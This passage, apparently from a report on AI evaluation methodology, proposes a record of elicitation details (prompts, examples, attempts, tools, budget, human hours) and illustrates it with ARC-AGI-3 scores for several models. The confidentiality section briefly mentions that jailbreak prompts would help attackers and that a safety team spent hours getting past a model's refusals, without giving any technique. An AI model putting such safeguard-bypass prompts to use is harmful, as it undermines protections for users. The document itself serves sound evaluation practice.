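The record below combines this guidance. Each item has a case from the evidence so far where that information changes how a reader should understand a score.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
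|---|---|---|
| Claim | Best performance, or a comparison under shared conditions | Google set Gemini Ultra's best score against an ordinary one for GPT-4 |
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort, safeguards and host | One host ignored gpt-oss's reasoning-effort setting |
| Prompt | Full text, template and rule for extracting answers | A new template added nine points to o3 Mini's GPQA score |
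| Solved examples | Number, source and order | Reordering five examples moved Qwen3-8B between 35.8% and 69.8% |
| Prompts tried | How many, who or what wrote them, and which ones failed | The best of 16 equally good prompts can look eight points too good |
| Tuning data | Which questions, and whether any also count towards the score | SAP's Text-to-SQL test reused nearly all of its tuning questions |
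| Attempts | Number per question, and how they become one score | o1-preview's "0 shot" 96.0% on MedQA apparently included a vote |
| Tools and context | Harness, tools, and what the model can remember between steps | Two memory settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
| Budget and cost | Limits on tokens and time, money spent, and whether the score was still rising | No model finished AISI's 32-step attack with less than 30 million tokens |
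| Effort per model | The same details for every model compared, plus hours of human work | Med-PaLM 2 had a scheme of 44 calls while GPT-4 had a plain prompt |

For the last item, the evaluator should give the number of prompts, tokens and hours for each model, not just a yes or no, so that readers can compare them. If a developer copied a rival's score from another report, it should say so and include whatever that report discloses about elicitation effort.

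The scores themselves go in two columns, one for the standard prompt or harness and one for high elicitation. A cell stays blank if nobody has published a run of that model in that setup. These are scores on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, in per cent:

| Model | Standard | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

Each column compares models under the same elicitation, and each row shows how much one model gains from elicitation. Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% are in different rows and columns, so comparing them mixes the difference between the models with the effect of elicitation. The table has no score for Sol in the same column as Astra's 99.9%, and Sol's 38.3% can't be used there because it comes from the public games.

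Each company's model may have a different setup in the second column, so that column compares whole systems rather than models alone. A blank cell doesn't mean that a model would do badly.

Many people who rely on scores won't read a ten-item record. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to consider readers without technical training, since evaluation results increasingly affect regulation and insurance. Ghosh and colleagues' website has a summary view for such readers, with plain warnings such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A headline could at least name the column the score comes from, as in "62.7% with the standard harness".

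### The record for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize, which ran Astra in two harnesses, disclosed more than most evaluators do. This is how the record looks for its two headline scores:

| Item | Standard harness, 62.7% | Provider Adapter, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Comparison through one minimal interface | Performance with the developer's own memory features |
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort |
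| Prompt | In the harness's public code | Partly hidden: even ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning that carries over |
| Solved examples | None | None |
| Prompts tried | Not published | Not tuned for these games; the number of settings OpenAI tried in July is not published |
| Tuning data | Not published | OpenAI recommended the memory settings after tests on the public games |
| Attempts | One run at each of six effort levels; the headline is the best | The same |
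| Tools and context | No tools; only the model's visible notes carry over | No added tools; retained reasoning, and compaction of long histories |
| Budget and cost | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Effort per model | The same harness for every model; hours not published | No published run for GPT-5.6 Sol; hours not published |

The missing items differ in importance. Picking the best of six effort levels hardly affects the Provider Adapter score, because all six scores are between 96.7% and 99.9%. The choice matters more in the Standard harness, where scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%. But ARC Prize published all of these scores, so readers can make a comparison at a single effort level.

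The number of settings OpenAI tried could matter more. If it tested dozens of combinations on the public games and recommended the best, some of Sol's improvement on those games would be due to luck. Astra's score is less likely to be inflated in this way because it comes from other games. Of the missing information, the hidden reasoning is the hardest to report.

### Cost

Running every model twice is expensive. Astra's twelve runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost $358,503, and a small research group couldn't pay for even one of them. At maximum effort, adding the Provider Adapter run to the Standard run raised the cost by two thirds.

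Most of the record doesn't require a second run, though. The prompt, the limits and the number of attempts are already in the evaluator's files and take little work to publish. Only the high-elicitation column needs more testing, and the evaluator can leave it blank. If the budget is small, it makes sense to fill it in for the models near the top, or wherever a different ranking would change a decision. The network leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, so an evaluator who tests a smaller sample should report its size and margin of error.

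Reporting also takes work. Ghosh and colleagues point out that evaluators haven't widely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, and propose extracting the details automatically from existing sources. That should work well for temperature, token limits and attempts if the evaluation software logs them. It won't recover prompts that somebody tried and deleted, so evaluators have to record those as they work.

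### Confidentiality

Publishing some elicitation details could do harm. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and published test questions could end up in training data. A company that has spent months building a harness may also not want to give it to competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that security and commercial value may explain why developers leave out elicitation details.

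Following STREAM, they recommend publishing as much as possible and giving the rest to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which checks that the elicitation followed good practice and says so publicly. For test questions, they suggest publishing one example with the dangerous parts removed.

Such a statement is credible only to the extent that the third party was free to disagree. For instance, OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Under a similar arrangement, readers would have to trust that the company's review hadn't softened the conclusion. The third party should therefore publish the terms of its access along with its verdict.

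Confidentiality also justifies withholding less than developers might claim. A company can disclose that it took a vote over 32 answers, tried 200 prompts and gave its rival's model one plain prompt, and doing so would not help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. Readers could identify most mixed comparisons from those numbers alone.

### Measuring human effort

Hours of human work are the weakest measure of elicitation effort in the record. An hour from an engineer who has tuned prompts for years isn't equivalent to an hour from a beginner. A developer may need only a day to tune prompts for a new model because it spent months on the previous one. If a program or an AI agent writes the prompts, the human hours may be close to zero even when the search was thorough.

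Effort is also hard to judge when it is reported as a total across tests. In the sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, an imaginary developer reports six full-time researchers for eight weeks, plus 160 hours from outside specialists and experts. That comes to 2,080 hours with a 40-hour week, but the total covers every test the company ran in-house, so a reader can't tell whether a particular test got 500 hours or five. Elsewhere in the sample text, the safety team spends 12 extra hours getting past refusals in one test. That figure is more informative because it is tied to a single result.

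A rough range for the time spent on tuning, such as less than a day, about a week or more than a month, would be enough to expose a very unequal comparison. Evaluators can add easier counts, such as the number of prompts tried and tokens used in tuning. They can also report how much the last few changes improved the score. If ten more prompts added nothing, further searching with that method would probably have added little.

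When comparing models, evaluators can also set the effort in advance, for example at 50 prompts and two working days per model. But an evaluator who knows one company's models well will tune those models better in the same two days, so evaluators should record who did the tuning and which models they had worked with before.
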